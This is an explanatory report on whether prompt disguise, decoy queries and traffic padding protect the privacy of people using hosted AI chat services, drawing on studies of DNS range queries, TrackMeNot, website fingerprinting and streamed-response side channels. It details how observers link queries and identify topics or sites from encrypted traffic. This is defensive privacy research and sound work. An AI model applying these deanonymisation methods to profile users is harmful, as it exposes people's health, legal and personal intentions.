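# Whether per-query obfuscation protects prompts sent to hosted AI models when an observer can link the queries

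## Who can watch a user's prompts, and what does obfuscation try to hide?

A hosted AI model runs on a company's servers, so every query crosses internet equipment that other people own. Encryption hides the words from those people but not from the company, which has to read the query to answer it. Users who want more privacy can turn to per-query obfuscation, which treats each query separately. Some methods change the query's wording, and others change the size of the encrypted messages that carry it. Researchers had tried the idea on website-name lookups, web searches and encrypted browsing before they applied it to chatbots.

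People seldom send just one query. A series of queries that an observer can link to the same user forms a session, which can reveal a purpose that no single query does.

### The path of one prompt

Suppose a person at home opens a chat service and asks about a medical symptom. The device first sends the service's name to a resolver, a server in the Domain Name System (DNS) that translates names into numerical IP addresses. *DNS Privacy Considerations* (Wicinski, 2021) singles out the name and the sender's IP address as the two items in such a request that are relevant to privacy. The resolver's operator, which for most households is the internet provider, thus learns that someone at this address uses this chat service, but learns nothing about the symptom. Browsers can store the resolver's reply, so one lookup may cover many prompts. Encrypting the lookup hides it from observers between the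 device and the resolver, but the resolver's operator still sees all of it.

Next the device opens a connection protected by TLS (Transport Layer Security), the encryption protocol behind "https" addresses. The first message normally carries the server's name unencrypted. In *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, Rescorla, Oku and colleagues (2026) specified a way to encrypt the name, but they acknowledge that an unencrypted DNS lookup or the server's IP address can still reveal it.

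Once a prompt is sent, anyone who handles the encrypted packets on the way can record their size, timing and direction. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, list an internet provider, a government agency and somebody on the same coffee-shop Wi-Fi as possible network observers. Outgoing traffic alone can help these observers infer what type of task a prompt contains. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, sent ten downloadable models prompts from six categories, including summarisation and code generation. The median encrypted request ranged from 77.5 bytes in one category to 1,388 in another. Using only the request traffic, a classifier (a program trained to sort examples into classes) picked the right category 52% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Pouryousef and colleagues regarded the request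 traffic as a shortcut for the classifier, since a user can lengthen a prompt without changing what it asks for.

The network observer's view is also limited. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find AI tools that staff use without permission, says that network capture gives only probabilistic answers and cannot attribute traffic to a particular user or program. When a family shares a home router, an outside observer generally sees one address for all of them.

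Some connections pass through a relay. *Oblivious HTTP*, by Thomson and Wood, describes a design in which the device encrypts its request for a gateway and sends it to the relay, which forwards it. The relay's operator can see the user's IP address but not the content, and the gateway's operator can see the content but not the address, as long as the two don't share what they know. A virtual private network (VPN), which Microsoft suggests to users worried about eavesdropping on their chats, is a simpler kind of relay. Its operator can see the traffic as the internet provider otherwise would.

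The provider, the company that runs the model, is at the end of the path. It decrypts the prompt and has the full text, usually together with an account name and the earlier conversation. It then encrypts the answer and sends it back along the same path.

### What encryption leaves visible

TLS conceals content well and length hardly at all. With the ciphers now in common use, as McDonald and Bar Or explain, the size of an encrypted message (the ciphertext) is the size of the original (the plaintext) plus a small constant:

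size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

An observer who knows C can subtract it. Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the current edition of the standard, warns that observers can exploit the length and timing of packets. This is easiest when there are few possible messages to tell apart, as with a video server that has a fixed catalogue. TLS includes a padding mechanism, but each application decides whether to use it. The padding is encrypted along with the content, so an observer cannot directly tell the two apart. Rescorla expects robust defences to add delays and extra traffic.

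A network observer can learn more from a chat answer that is streamed than from one sent in one piece, whose length gives away little. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, and chat services commonly send the text as it is produced so that the reader does not have to wait. OpenAI's *Streaming events* describes such a feed, in which the user's program receives the answer in chunks. If every token is sent in its own message, an observer of a 300-token answer sees 300 sizes and the 299 gaps between them, instead of a single size. The sizes follow the lengths of the tokens, while the gaps depend on how quickly the model generates text and how the service and the network deliver it. Some services put several tokens into each message, which makes this series of sizes and gaps shorter and coarser. Whisper Leak, the attack that McDonald and Bar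 Or tested, uses such a series to identify the topic of a prompt.

### Disguising the words and padding the traffic

Obfuscation disguises a prompt before it reaches the provider. Software on the user's device might swap a real name for an invented one or replace words at random. It might also send decoys, false queries that make the real one harder to pick out. Some schemes guarantee differential privacy, which limits how far one noisy release can shift an observer's beliefs. Under any of these schemes, the model still has to return something useful, so whatever meaning the answer depends on must either survive the disguise or be recoverable afterwards.

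Traffic padding adds bytes to the encrypted messages without changing the text. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions* describes a field of random characters that OpenAI adds to streamed events by default to even out their sizes. Developers who trust the network can turn it off to save bandwidth.

Padding messages and disguising prompts can't replace each other. A provider that pads its messages still reads the prompt, and a network observer can still record the sizes of the messages in a streamed answer and the time between them, even if the prompt is perfectly disguised.

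| Measure | What it changes | Observer it addresses | What that observer still has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt disguise | The wording of a prompt, or the queries that accompany it | Provider | The disguised text, the account, the IP address, the conversation history |
| Traffic padding | The sizes of encrypted messages | Network observer | Timing, direction, the IP addresses at both ends of the connection |

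The last column matters most for a session. Both measures leave in place the information that ties one query to the next.

### How separate queries become a session

Protecting a user's intent is harder than protecting a single query, which means keeping the observer unsure what that query was about. For example, an employee who is planning to resign might ask a chatbot about notice periods, non-compete clauses and health insurance between jobs, all in one week. Many people ask each of these questions for various reasons, but few ask all three in the same week unless they are thinking of leaving. Even if obfuscation worked as designed and removed the employee's and employer's names from every prompt, the provider could still infer the planned resignation from the series.

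The provider first has to link the queries, which means establishing that they belong together. An account makes this trivial because every prompt is sent under the user's login. Without an account, the provider can use the IP address. Thomson and Wood point out that a server can correlate requests from one address over time and build up a profile, even if the address doesn't lead to a named person. Wicinski adds that when several users share an address, the port number in the request can help to separate them. Devices also keep connections open to save time, and requests sent over one connection normally come from one device. The network observer can also use addresses and connections, but not the account name or the text, which are encrypted.

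Unlike simple lookups, chat queries are linked by their conversation history. A follow-up such as "what about the second option?" means nothing without the previous answer, so the provider has to connect the two to respond. Thomson and Wood describe Oblivious HTTP as having limited use for a similar reason. It removes links between requests at the connection level, which helps only if the application carries no state from one request to the next. They also warn that a server can match a new request to an old response if the user drew on that response in writing the request. Many messages in ordinary conversation draw on earlier responses in this way.

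Even if a user avoids all of this, the subject matter of their queries can still link them. Thomson and Wood's design is meant to make independent requests linkable only by their content, but content still gives an observer a lot of information when someone pursues one unusual subject for days. In DNS traffic, a user's habits can be enough to link their activity. Wicinski cites a study in which a classifier used lookup patterns to establish 73.1% of day-to-day links correctly. That figure includes cases where the classifier correctly reported that a user was absent the next day, so it is not purely a recognition rate.

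### How often an alarm is right

Tests of how well an observer can do often report recall and precision. Recall is the share of true cases that the observer flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are true. If true cases are rare, an observer who flags every query has perfect recall but almost no precision.

Many of these tests take place in a closed world, where every item belongs to a known list of candidates. In the test by Pouryousef and colleagues, the classifier had to choose among the six prompt categories, and the benchmark contained equal numbers of prompts from each. Real users also ask for recipes and birthday poems. A classifier with no category for these would misclassify them all, so accuracy in a closed world can be a poor guide to accuracy on a live network.

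Equal numbers also hide the base rate, which is how common the target is in the traffic as a whole. Say that one query on a sensitive topic occurs for every 10,000 others, a ratio that McDonald and Bar Or also use. The observer's classifier has 20% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one harmless query in a thousand. Among a million harmless queries there will then be 100 sensitive ones. The classifier catches 20 of those and raises 1,000 false alarms, so 20 alarms in 1,020 are right, or about 2%. In general, with N harmless queries for each sensitive one,

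precision = recall ÷ (recall + N × false-alarm rate)

Even if a classifier caught all 100 sensitive queries at the same false-alarm rate, only 9% of its alarms would be correct. At 20% recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.002%, or 20 in a million, for half the alarms to be correct. Rates this low are hard to measure, since an experimenter would need 50,000 harmless queries to expect one false alarm.

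An alarm that is right 2% of the time is still useful to some observers. It raises the chance that a flagged query is sensitive from about 0.01% to 2%, a roughly 200-fold increase, and gives the observer a short list of users to keep watching.

### What a second observation adds

Suppose a million users have no interest in the sensitive topic and 100 interested users each ask about it twice. The observer can link each user's two queries and acts only when both raise an alarm. If the two alarms are independent, an interested user has a 20% × 20%, or 4%, chance of setting off both, so the observer flags four of the 100. An uninterested user has a one-in-a-million chance, so the observer also flags one of them. Four in five double alarms are therefore correct, compared with one in fifty single alarms, but the observer misses 96 of the 100 interested users.

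That result depends mostly on the two alarms being independent, and for real users they are not very independent. An accountant who asks about financial rules all day may trip an alarm for money laundering because answers on the two subjects are similar, and if one question trips it, the next probably will too. Suppose that one in ten of the uninterested users who set off a first alarm also set off a second. The observer then gets 100 false double alarms and four correct ones, and precision is back to about 4%. If the second alarm repeats the first for every user, the observer learns nothing from it.

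Pouryousef and colleagues measured both effects, but not on one person's separate chats. They recorded the traffic of teams of AI agents, programs that carry out a task by calling a model repeatedly, and used a classifier to identify which of ten types of task a team was doing. In teams whose members all communicated directly, the classifier was 66.5% accurate with one agent's traffic and 84.3% accurate with traffic from up to four, because each agent exposed a different part of the work. Overlapping evidence added almost nothing. When the classifier had to identify which model was answering, it was 87.8% accurate using packet-size measurements alone, but removing them from the full set of measurements barely changed its accuracy (95.7% with them, 95.8% without), because other measurements carried the same information. There is less evidence about repeated chats by the same user. McDonald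 and Bar Or expected that several suspicious conversations from one person would raise an observer's confidence, but they did not test this.

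## What happened when DNS lookups and web searches were hidden among decoys?

When someone visits a web page, the DNS resolver receives several lookups, because the browser has to look up every server that supplies part of the page. The early schemes for hiding lookups among decoys treated each one as if it were unrelated to the others. Tools that hid web searches among decoys had a similar weakness. These tools are the nearest precedent for disguised prompts, because a search, like a prompt, consists of words a person typed.

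### One real name among N

Zhao, Hori and Sakurai (2007), in *Analysis of Privacy Disclosure in DNS Query*, proposed a way to hide lookups from the resolver's operator, who can read them even when DNS is encrypted. Their scheme, called the range query, uses software on the user's device that keeps a large database of valid domain names. When the browser needs the address for one name, the software picks N−1 others at random and sends all N lookups to the resolver. After all the replies arrive, it passes the one the browser needs to the browser and discards the rest. The resolver needs no changes. The user chooses N, and more decoys give more privacy but make browsing slower.

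Zhao and colleagues claimed that the resolver's operator would have only a 1/N chance of guessing the real name. That is reasonable for a single lookup, at least if the real name is about as popular as the decoys. But they recommended the scheme for web browsing, where single lookups are uncommon. Herrmann, Maaß and Federrath (2014) tested it for that use in *Evaluating the Security of a DNS Query Obfuscation Scheme* and found that it gave far less protection than the 1/N claim implied.

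### How a page's lookups give it away

Many pages load images, adverts or buttons from other companies' servers, and each server's name needs its own lookup. Herrmann and colleagues use "query pattern" to mean the full set of names looked up when someone visits a site. The pattern is much the same on every visit, so anyone can learn it by visiting the site.

The example is the website of Rape Crisis, a British charity for survivors of sexual violence. Loading its page also required lookups for Twitter and the charity's London branch. With N = 3, the software sends three blocks of lookups, each with one real domain name and two decoys. The table shows organisations instead of domain names.

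| Block | What the resolver receives |
|---|---|
| 1 | CNN, Rape Crisis, FeedPress |
| 2 | GitHub, Twitter, eBay |
| 3 | Rape Crisis London, YouTube, Skype |

Someone who saw only block 1 would have a one-in-three chance of guessing right, and there are 27 ways to pick one name from each block. But the resolver's operator can compare the blocks with a catalogue of query patterns. The later blocks don't contain the servers that CNN's page draws on, so the user wasn't visiting CNN. Only Rape Crisis has its whole pattern in the blocks. Herrmann and colleagues call this a semantic intersection attack.

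The decoys fail because the software draws each one independently. Take N = 50, a database of 216,925 names (the size in Herrmann and colleagues' main tests) and a page that needs 13 lookups. The first block contains 49 decoys, so the chance that it includes the main name of some particular other site is 49 in 216,925, or about 1 in 4,400. The other 12 blocks contain 588 decoys between them, which gives any particular name a 0.27% chance of being there. If a site has one main name and two supporting names, and the page the user really wants shares none of them, the chance that all three turn up in the right places is

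(49 ÷ 216,925) × (588 ÷ 216,925)² ≈ 1 in 600 million

Even if there were 92,880 such sites, the decoys would imitate one of them in only about one visit in 6,500. Sites that need no other server give the user some cover because they are much easier to imitate by accident. The main name only has to appear in the first block.

### What the simulation found

In May 2013 Herrmann and colleagues sent an automated browser to the 100,000 most popular websites on a public ranking. They recorded lookup patterns for 92,880 sites, containing 216,925 different names. The average pattern had 13 names and the longest had 315. They then simulated a visit to each site behind range queries and counted how many of the recorded sites fitted the lookups. If only one did, the observer had identified the site.

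The result depends on whether the observer can tell the blocks apart. A browser has to fetch the page from its main server before it can look up the other names the page needs, so the first block arrives on its own. It then sends the remaining lookups in parallel, so their blocks run together. Herrmann and colleagues considered this the more realistic case. They also tested an observer who estimates the pattern's length (the number of names it contains) from the total number of lookups. In a third case, every block stays separate, as it would if a scheme sent each block as a single message.

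| N | Median number of candidates, blocks run together | Sites identified, blocks run together | Sites identified, length estimated | Sites identified, blocks separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 62% | 94% | 97% |
| 50 | 3 | 8% | 83% | 89% |
| 100 | 6 | 1% | 80% | 87% |

If the blocks run together and the observer ignores the pattern's length, few sites have a unique match when N is large, but the lists of candidates are still short. At N = 50, where Zhao and colleagues' claim implies 50 equally likely names, half of the sites had three or fewer candidates. At N = 100, no site had more than 18.

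Estimating the length raised the share of identified sites at N = 50 from 8% to 83%. The arithmetic above suggests this is probably because most accidental matches are sites with a single name, which an observer can rule out on seeing that the page needed about 13. Adding decoys does little against an observer who estimates length. Ten times as many lookups lowered the share only from 94% to 80%, and earlier measurements had put the median delay at N = 100 above 1.2 seconds. Enlarging the decoy database from 2,000 names to 200,000 helped modestly, lowering the share from 19% to 9% at N = 50 with the blocks run together and no estimate of length.

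Some of the simulation's assumptions favour the observer. It covered only home pages, and the observer's catalogue contained every site the simulated user visited. It also ignored how caching affects the real lookups. A browser that has just loaded a Twitter button on one site may not look up Twitter again for the next, so the observer may see an incomplete pattern. Herrmann and colleagues replied that the resolver's operator knows how long each answer stays valid and can fill in the missing lookups. They added that an operator without a full catalogue could visit unfamiliar names as they came in and identify the site slightly later. These replies are plausible, but the simulation did not test them. It also left out sites that change over time and the lookups browsers make in advance for links the user might click.

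### Decoys drawn as whole sites

Herrmann and colleagues also simulated a remedy. The software drew N−1 whole patterns of the same length as the real one, rather than individual names, and joined two shorter patterns when necessary. Every decoy site therefore came with all its supporting names. The observer always had exactly N candidates, whether N was 10, 50 or 100, so the revised scheme provided the protection that Zhao and colleagues had claimed for the original.

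Choosing decoys whose patterns are as long as the real site's is hard in practice because the software must pick them before the browser has downloaded the page and revealed how many lookups will follow. The software could rely on a stored copy of the site's pattern, but sites change. If the real page needs 14 names and all the decoys have 13, the observer can identify the real site. Herrmann and colleagues suggested rounding each pattern up to a multiple of some number and filling the gap with extra lookups. That would tolerate small errors, though they did not simulate it. They also suggested varying N from block to block, which would disrupt the observer's estimate of the pattern's length but would not help if the observer could tell the blocks apart.

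The remedy also works on one visit at a time, making each decoy site complete but not making the decoys of one visit fit with those of the next. Someone who reads about the same illness on five websites in one evening would leave five sets of N candidates, and the illness might well be the only subject that appears in all five. Herrmann and colleagues did not simulate a series of visits, but researchers have studied the equivalent problem in web search.

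### How TrackMeNot hid searches, and how a user's history exposed them

In 2006 AOL released the search queries of 650,000 users. It had replaced their names with pseudonyms, but some users were still identifiable from their queries. TrackMeNot, a free browser extension, came out that August, and Howe and Nissenbaum (2008) reported more than 350,000 downloads. The extension leaves the user's searches unchanged and sends decoy searches in the background, so that the search company cannot tell which interests are real.

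TrackMeNot starts with a list of queries from news feeds and popular searches, and from time to time sends one to the search engine as a decoy. It replaces older entries in the list with words from the results pages, so the decoys gradually move towards subjects that the user searches for. It copies the technical details of the user's browser and sometimes clicks on a result, avoiding adverts. Because people often rephrase a search several times in a row, it can also send bursts of related queries.

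With TrackMeNot, the search company still receives every real query in full, along with the user's IP address and cookies. TrackMeNot isn't designed to prevent linking, so it protects users only if the company can't separate the real queries from the decoys.

Peddinti and Saxena, in *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, tested whether a search company could tell a user's real searches from the decoys sent by TrackMeNot, a browser extension. They chose 60 people from AOL's three-month search logs. The first two months served as the history the company would have had before each person installed TrackMeNot. They then replayed the third month's searches in a browser running the extension. They also ran TrackMeNot by itself for a week to collect 42,334 sample decoys, and trained standard classifiers on these samples and each user's history.

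On average, the classifiers found 48.88% of the real searches and mistook 0.02% of the decoys for real ones. They found every real search for some users and fewer than one in ten for others. The 48.88% comes from using the best of three classifiers, and a search company would not know in advance which one that was. But Peddinti and Saxena left the classifiers on their default settings and gave them only two months of history, and they expected a real search company, with far longer records, to do better.

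When Peddinti and Saxena trained the classifiers on a different user's searches, the classifiers found none of the real searches for any of the three people tested. Software that groups similar queries without labelled examples also failed, putting real searches and decoys together. Three people are a small sample, but the result suggests that the decoys were hard to recognise without a record of the same user's earlier searches. SimAttack, by Petit and colleagues (2016), also relies on such records. It measures how close each query is to profiles that an observer has built from users' earlier activity. Petit and colleagues tried it on TrackMeNot and on searches sent through Tor, an anonymity network.

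Peddinti and Saxena also tested five decoy rates for one user, the fastest being ten a minute. Their most consistent classifier found 56.25% of the real searches at every rate, and they concluded that sending decoys faster may not help. Their figures support this for recall but not for precision. At 30 decoys an hour, the classifier made no false alarms, but at ten a minute it mistook 0.06% of decoys for real searches. Ten a minute, sent nonstop, adds up to 432,000 decoys in 30 days, which would produce about 260 false alarms. Most people in the AOL logs made fewer than 100 searches in three months, or about 33 a month, of which the classifier would find 19. Only about 7% of the queries it picked out would then be real. Sending decoys that fast would give some protection, but it would also be easy to notice, and a search company can block the user or demand proof that a human is typing.

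### Why decoys stand out when searches share a topic

An observer with no record of a user's past searches can still compare the current ones with each other. In *OB-PWS* (2012), Balsa, Troncoso and Díaz analysed six tools that hide searches among decoys and found vulnerabilities in their designs. In the doctoral thesis *Chaff-based profile obfuscation* (2019), Balsa extended the analysis and included newer tools.

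GooPIR, one of the tools in the thesis, resembles a range query for words. It joins each real query to k−1 decoys, sends them together as a single search and shows the user only the results for the real one. Because they are sent together, an observer can't use timing to tell them apart. To make the real query harder to identify, GooPIR also picks decoys that are about as common on the web as the real words. It always sends a given query with the same decoys, because if the decoys changed each time, an observer could identify a repeated query as the only one that recurred.

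Balsa shows that this is not enough when a user makes several searches on one subject. Suppose that k = 3 and the search company receives these sets:

- lion, airport, vacancy
- song, shower, leopard
- stock, tiger, ribbon

Each set on its own hides which of its three queries is real. But of the 27 ways to choose one query from each set, only one is a series about big cats. Herrmann and colleagues found the same weakness in range queries, but here the observer only needs to know which words have related meanings, rather than have a catalogue of patterns.

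Choosing decoys by topic doesn't solve the problem either. Plausibly deniable search, a scheme by Murugesan and Clifton, replaces the user's query with a standard one of similar meaning and sends it in a fixed set of queries that are about equally plausible but concern different topics. Murugesan and Clifton acknowledged that it may not protect people who refine a search in several steps, because the decoys in one set need not follow from those in the set before. Balsa adds that the designer and the observer may sort queries into different topics. A designer might classify Justin Bieber, *Toy Story* and Disneyland as music, cartoons and amusement parks, and hide them among decoys about history, physics and cars. An observer who has a category for children's entertainment will see three queries in it and no similar group among the decoys.

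### When the rule for making decoys gives them away

Rebollo-Monedero and Forné tried to disguise a user's whole profile, meaning the share of searches that goes to each topic. Their method uses decoys to bring the profile closer to that of the average user. If decoys make up a share ρ of all queries, then for each topic

observed share = (1 − ρ) × real share + ρ × decoy share

where the decoy share is the proportion of the decoys that concern the topic. In one of Balsa's examples, a topic accounts for 20% of the user's searches but only 10% of the average user's. If half of all queries are decoys, the method can make the observed profile match the average exactly. If only a quarter are, the topic's observed share drops to 15%. That is still above average, so the method spends no decoys on it. An observer who knows the rule can tell that every search on this topic is real. Dividing the 15%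 by 1 − ρ, or 0.75, then recovers the true share of 20%.

The observer needs an estimate of ρ, but Balsa argues that they can get one from the total number of queries and the software's default settings. Even when enough decoys are sent to produce a perfectly average profile, an observer who knows ρ can rule out many of the real profiles that could have produced it.

A similar problem affects PRAW, a tool whose designers measured privacy by how different the observed profile was from the real one. They reported a similarity of 0.17 with two decoy page visits for each real one and 0.07 with ten, on a scale where 1 means identical. A lower score does not necessarily mean better protection, because if the software reliably moves a profile by a certain distance, an observer can discard every candidate that is much nearer or farther away. More generally, Balsa criticizes the designers for comparing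 the real profile with the one the observer receives instead of the one the observer can reconstruct. *Quantifying Web-Search Privacy* (Gervais, Shokri and colleagues, 2014) also addresses how to measure such protection once an observer links a user's searches.

TrackMeNot's developers made the decoys more lifelike. In *TrackMeNot* (2011), Toubiana and colleagues conceded that the first versions had been fairly simple and gave no strong privacy guarantees. Their new design records how often and when a user searches for each topic, and can then invent interests that follow the same pattern. If the user often searches for gardening, the extension might search for sailing just as often. According to Balsa, this splits the profile into entirely real topics and entirely false ones. An observer who takes a real topic and its false match, and discards one at random, has a 50% chance of removing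 a whole false interest, however many decoys it contains.

For DNS, copying whole patterns restored the missing protection because software can collect the patterns in advance by visiting the sites. This doesn't work for searches, because nobody can list everything a person might look up, and the software has to send its decoys before it knows what the user will search for next. Balsa considers this one of the main obstacles and doubts that a tool based on decoys alone can be both practical and reliable. Decoy prompts for a chatbot would face the same obstacle and would also have to imitate longer texts. Balsa thinks combining decoys with anonymous browsing could make up for some of the weaknesses, because the search company would then also have trouble linking the queries.

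Mac Aonghusa and Leith (2016), in *It wasn't me! Plausible Deniability in Web Search*, examined whether users could credibly deny an interest in a topic. They found easily detectable threats to this deniability for every topic they tested. Adding noise queries and disguising which results the user clicked did not change this.

### How the developers defended their tools

To answer some of the criticism, Toubiana and colleagues tested TrackMeNot against software that search companies could use to detect automated queries in general. The software did not pick out the decoys. They also found that the decoys had influenced the interest profiles that one search engine showed its users. Balsa objects that the software had not been trained on TrackMeNot's queries, and that the profiles show only that the search engine was not filtering out the decoys.

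Both sides are partly right because they have different observers in mind. An advertising system that processes millions of profiles may never filter out one extension's decoys, and TrackMeNot did change the record such a system uses. Peddinti and Saxena's results matter to someone who fears that the company, or an investigator with access to its logs, will try to remove the decoys.

Decoys cause a problem even when nobody filters them out, because the company then treats them as the user's own interests. Early critics of TrackMeNot worried about false searches for subjects such as HIV, drug use and bombs. The developers replied that users could choose which news feeds supplied the initial queries. But if the extension avoids all sensitive subjects, any sensitive search must be the user's own.

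Houssiau and colleagues report in *Web Privacy* that some developers have also defended obfuscation as a protest against mass data collection rather than a way to give individuals robust privacy. On that view, it matters little if a classifier recovers half of one person's searches, as long as enough people use the tool to make the company's records less valuable. That aim is coherent, but Howe and Nissenbaum also presented TrackMeNot as protection against data profiling, and many of the people who downloaded it may have relied on it for that.

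The two aims can also conflict. A protest works best if the company notices it, but a user who wants the decoys to pass as real searches needs the tool to stay hidden, which limits how many it can send. Decoys might still help a user deny a particular search, for example in court, but Balsa points out that this helps only if the user can dispute the record before anyone acts on it.

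## Does encrypting and padding web traffic hide which sites a person visits?

Decoys are meant for observers who can read the queries. A network observer can't read encrypted traffic, but may still recognise which web page someone is loading. Loading a page makes the browser and the servers exchange a particular series of messages, and an observer who has recorded that series before may recognise it. Researchers call this recognition website fingerprinting.

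### How an observer recognises a page

The images, scripts and adverts that a browser downloads differ from page to page, and so do the sizes and order of the replies. The observer searches the size, direction and timing of the packets for features, which are measurements that differ between pages but stay fairly constant across visits to the same page.

One useful feature is the burst, a run of packets in the same direction. Miller, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *I Know Why You Went to the Clinic*, give an example with six packets, where outgoing sizes are positive and incoming sizes negative:

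+1420, +310, −1420, −810, +530, −1080

Adding up the packet sizes in each run gives a request of 1,730 bytes with a reply of 2,230, then a request of 530 with a reply of 1,080. These totals vary less between visits than the sizes of single packets do, because the network may split the same reply differently each time.

To train a classifier, the observer visits each page of interest many times and labels the recorded traffic with the page's name. Repeated visits are necessary because adverts change and the browser may already have stored some of the images. The classifier learns which traffic features go with which page, and the observer then runs it on the user's traffic.

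### Why fingerprinting works even over Tor

Tor sends traffic through three relays. The operator of the first, called the guard, can see the user's IP address, and the operator of the last, the exit relay, can see the site, but neither can see both. Fingerprinting undermines this separation because it can let the guard's operator or the user's internet provider, who already know the IP address, recognise the site from its traffic.

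Tor also packs all data into cells of about 512 bytes, which removes most differences in packet size. But a 100-kilobyte page still needs about 200 cells and a 500-kilobyte page about 1,000, and each page still produces a particular order of outgoing and incoming cells. In *Deep Fingerprinting*, Sirinam, Imani and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on that order alone. Earlier attacks had already improved quickly. The first one on Tor had a 3% success rate among 775 pages, while later ones exceeded 90% among 100 pages, according to *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (Juarez, Afroz and colleagues, 2014).

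The strongest recent evidence comes from Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*. They ran a guard relay and recorded real Tor users' traffic as background, without storing IP addresses or trying to identify the sites. Their automated browsers then visited 103 chosen pages at least 200 times each from several countries. They trained classifiers on the visits from Australia and tested them on visits from Canada. With ten background visits for every visit to a chosen page, Deep Fingerprinting, one of the classifiers, had 92.2% recall and 95.6% precision.

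Some newer classifiers that rely more on timing failed the same test. One of them, Robust Fingerprinting, found 3.1% of the visits to the chosen pages, but 96.8% when trained on data from both countries. The connection to the guard was about 150 milliseconds slower from Australia than from Canada, so the timing the classifier had learned no longer applied. The number and order of the cells were enough to identify a page without timing.

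Splitting the traffic makes it much harder for a guard to identify the sites a person visits. Tor can now divide a page load between two routes with different guards, using a feature called Conflux that its developers introduced to reduce congestion. When Shadbeh and colleagues tested a guard that carried only one of the routes, the Deep Fingerprinting attack had a recall of 28.7%. But Tor sends more traffic over the faster route. When they slowed the competing guards by 128 milliseconds, their own guard received more of each page, and the Robust Fingerprinting attack identified 88.1% of the visits at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Splitting doesn't hinder an internet provider, which can see both routes.

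### What padding did for encrypted DNS

DNS messages are short, so padding them adds little traffic. Without padding, an observer can easily tell an encrypted lookup for "en.wikipedia.org" from one for "bit.ly" by its length. The standard advice is to pad each query to a multiple of 128 bytes and each reply to a multiple of 468. That advice came from a study of individual lookups, but opening a page usually takes several, as the range-query tests showed.

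Bushart and Rossow (2019), in *Padding Ain't Enough*, examined the whole series. In their example, a browser visiting wikiquote.org first looks up that name. It looks up www.wikiquote.org 287 milliseconds later, and after another 211 milliseconds it looks up meta.wikimedia.org and upload.wikimedia.org together. All four padded replies are 468 bytes long, so their sizes give nothing away. But the observer can still write down the visit as

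reply, gap of 256–511 ms, reply, gap of 128–255 ms, reply, reply

The gaps are grouped into broad ranges, each twice as wide as the one before, so that small network delays rarely change the result. Bushart and Rossow compared each new series with recorded ones and picked the site with the closest matches. In a closed world of the 10,000 most popular websites, they identified at least half of the test visits for 80.2% of the sites, and every test visit for 32.0%. In an open world, where users also visit sites the observer has not recorded, they could recognise 40% of the visits they were looking for with a false classification rate of 10%.

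Siby, Juarez and colleagues (2019), in *Encrypted DNS ⟹ Privacy?*, compared several protections and mainly studied DNS over HTTPS, which carries lookups inside ordinary encrypted web connections. Their classifier used the sizes and directions of one or two consecutive messages or bursts. Without padding, it reached about 90% precision and recall among 1,500 pages, using roughly 124 times less data than fingerprinting the web traffic itself would need. They then tested the protections in closed worlds of 700 pages. The figures are averages over all the pages.

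| Protection | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Padding to multiples of 128 bytes | 71.0% | 70.0% |
| Recommended padding (128 for queries, 468 for replies) | 45.2% | 44.8% |
| Padding to multiples of 128 bytes, with an ad blocker | 34.1% | 35.2% |
| Every message the same size (simulated) | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| DNS over Tor | 3.5% | 3.7% |
| DNS over TLS, with replies padded to multiples of 128 bytes | 41.9% | 42.1% |

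A random guess would be right once in 700 times, or 0.14%, so the classifier did about 300 times better than chance against the recommended padding. The ad blocker helped because it changed which lookups the browser made, which altered the series as well as the sizes. DNS over TLS, which encrypts lookups on a dedicated connection, protected users better than DNS over HTTPS with similar padding because its message sizes varied less.

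Tor protected DNS much better than it protects web browsing. A lookup or its reply fits into one or two cells, whereas a web page fills hundreds, so lookups for different pages look much more alike. The classifier still did about 25 times better than chance over Tor. The pages it confused with one another fell into six groups, and Siby and colleagues could identify a page's group with reasonable accuracy, so a user's page was hidden only among the others in its group, not among all 700.

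The 7.0% result for equal-sized messages applies to an observer who ignores timing, which Siby and colleagues left out of their features because they had found it unreliable. Bushart and Rossow used timing and concluded that even perfect padding was not enough. They assumed that the observer could collect training data from the same place in the network as the user, as a Wi-Fi operator can. Timing can identify a site when the observer has trained under similar network conditions, but Shadbeh and colleagues' results for Australia and Canada suggest that it may be worthless otherwise.

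Padding is not enough to hide which sites a person visits, because it changes only the size of each message. A site that needs 30 lookups still produces more replies than one that needs four. The order of the messages also stays the same, because it depends on how the page loads. The semantic intersection attack on range queries used the same kind of pattern, though there the observer could read the names. As Rescorla noted for TLS, a robust defence would also need delays and extra traffic.

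### What a sequence of pages adds

Millions of people use the websites of Bank of America and the healthcare provider Kaiser Permanente, so knowing that someone is visiting one of them may reveal little, but the pages they open can point to an illness or a financial problem. Miller and colleagues tried to identify pages within ten sites, including those two, the Mayo Clinic, Planned Parenthood and the legal-services company LegalZoom. They selected about 500 pages from each site and recorded 463,125 page loads.

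Miller and colleagues' classifier was right 72% of the time when it judged each page load separately. They then used the links between pages, since a user's next page is probably one that the current page links to. On the Planned Parenthood site, for example, the average page linked to about 24 of the 476 pages in the test. They combined the links with the traffic in a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for reconstructing a series of hidden steps from uncertain observations. For each page load, the classifier rated how well every page on the site fitted the traffic. The model then found the most likely path that followed the site's links, so a later page could correct a guess about an earlier one.

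Using the sequence of pages raised accuracy from 72% to 89%, removing about three-fifths of the errors. Most of the gain came with the second page, and all of it had come by about the 15th. This is good evidence that protection measured on one page overstates how well a whole visit is protected, though the test favoured the observer in some ways. It used one tab at a time and assumed that users move only along links and that the observer can tell where one page load ends and the next begins. In other ways it was harder for the observer, because the browser's cache was on and the classifier had trained with different cookies from the simulated user's. Such conditions changed the attacks' measured accuracy by as much as 18 percentage points.

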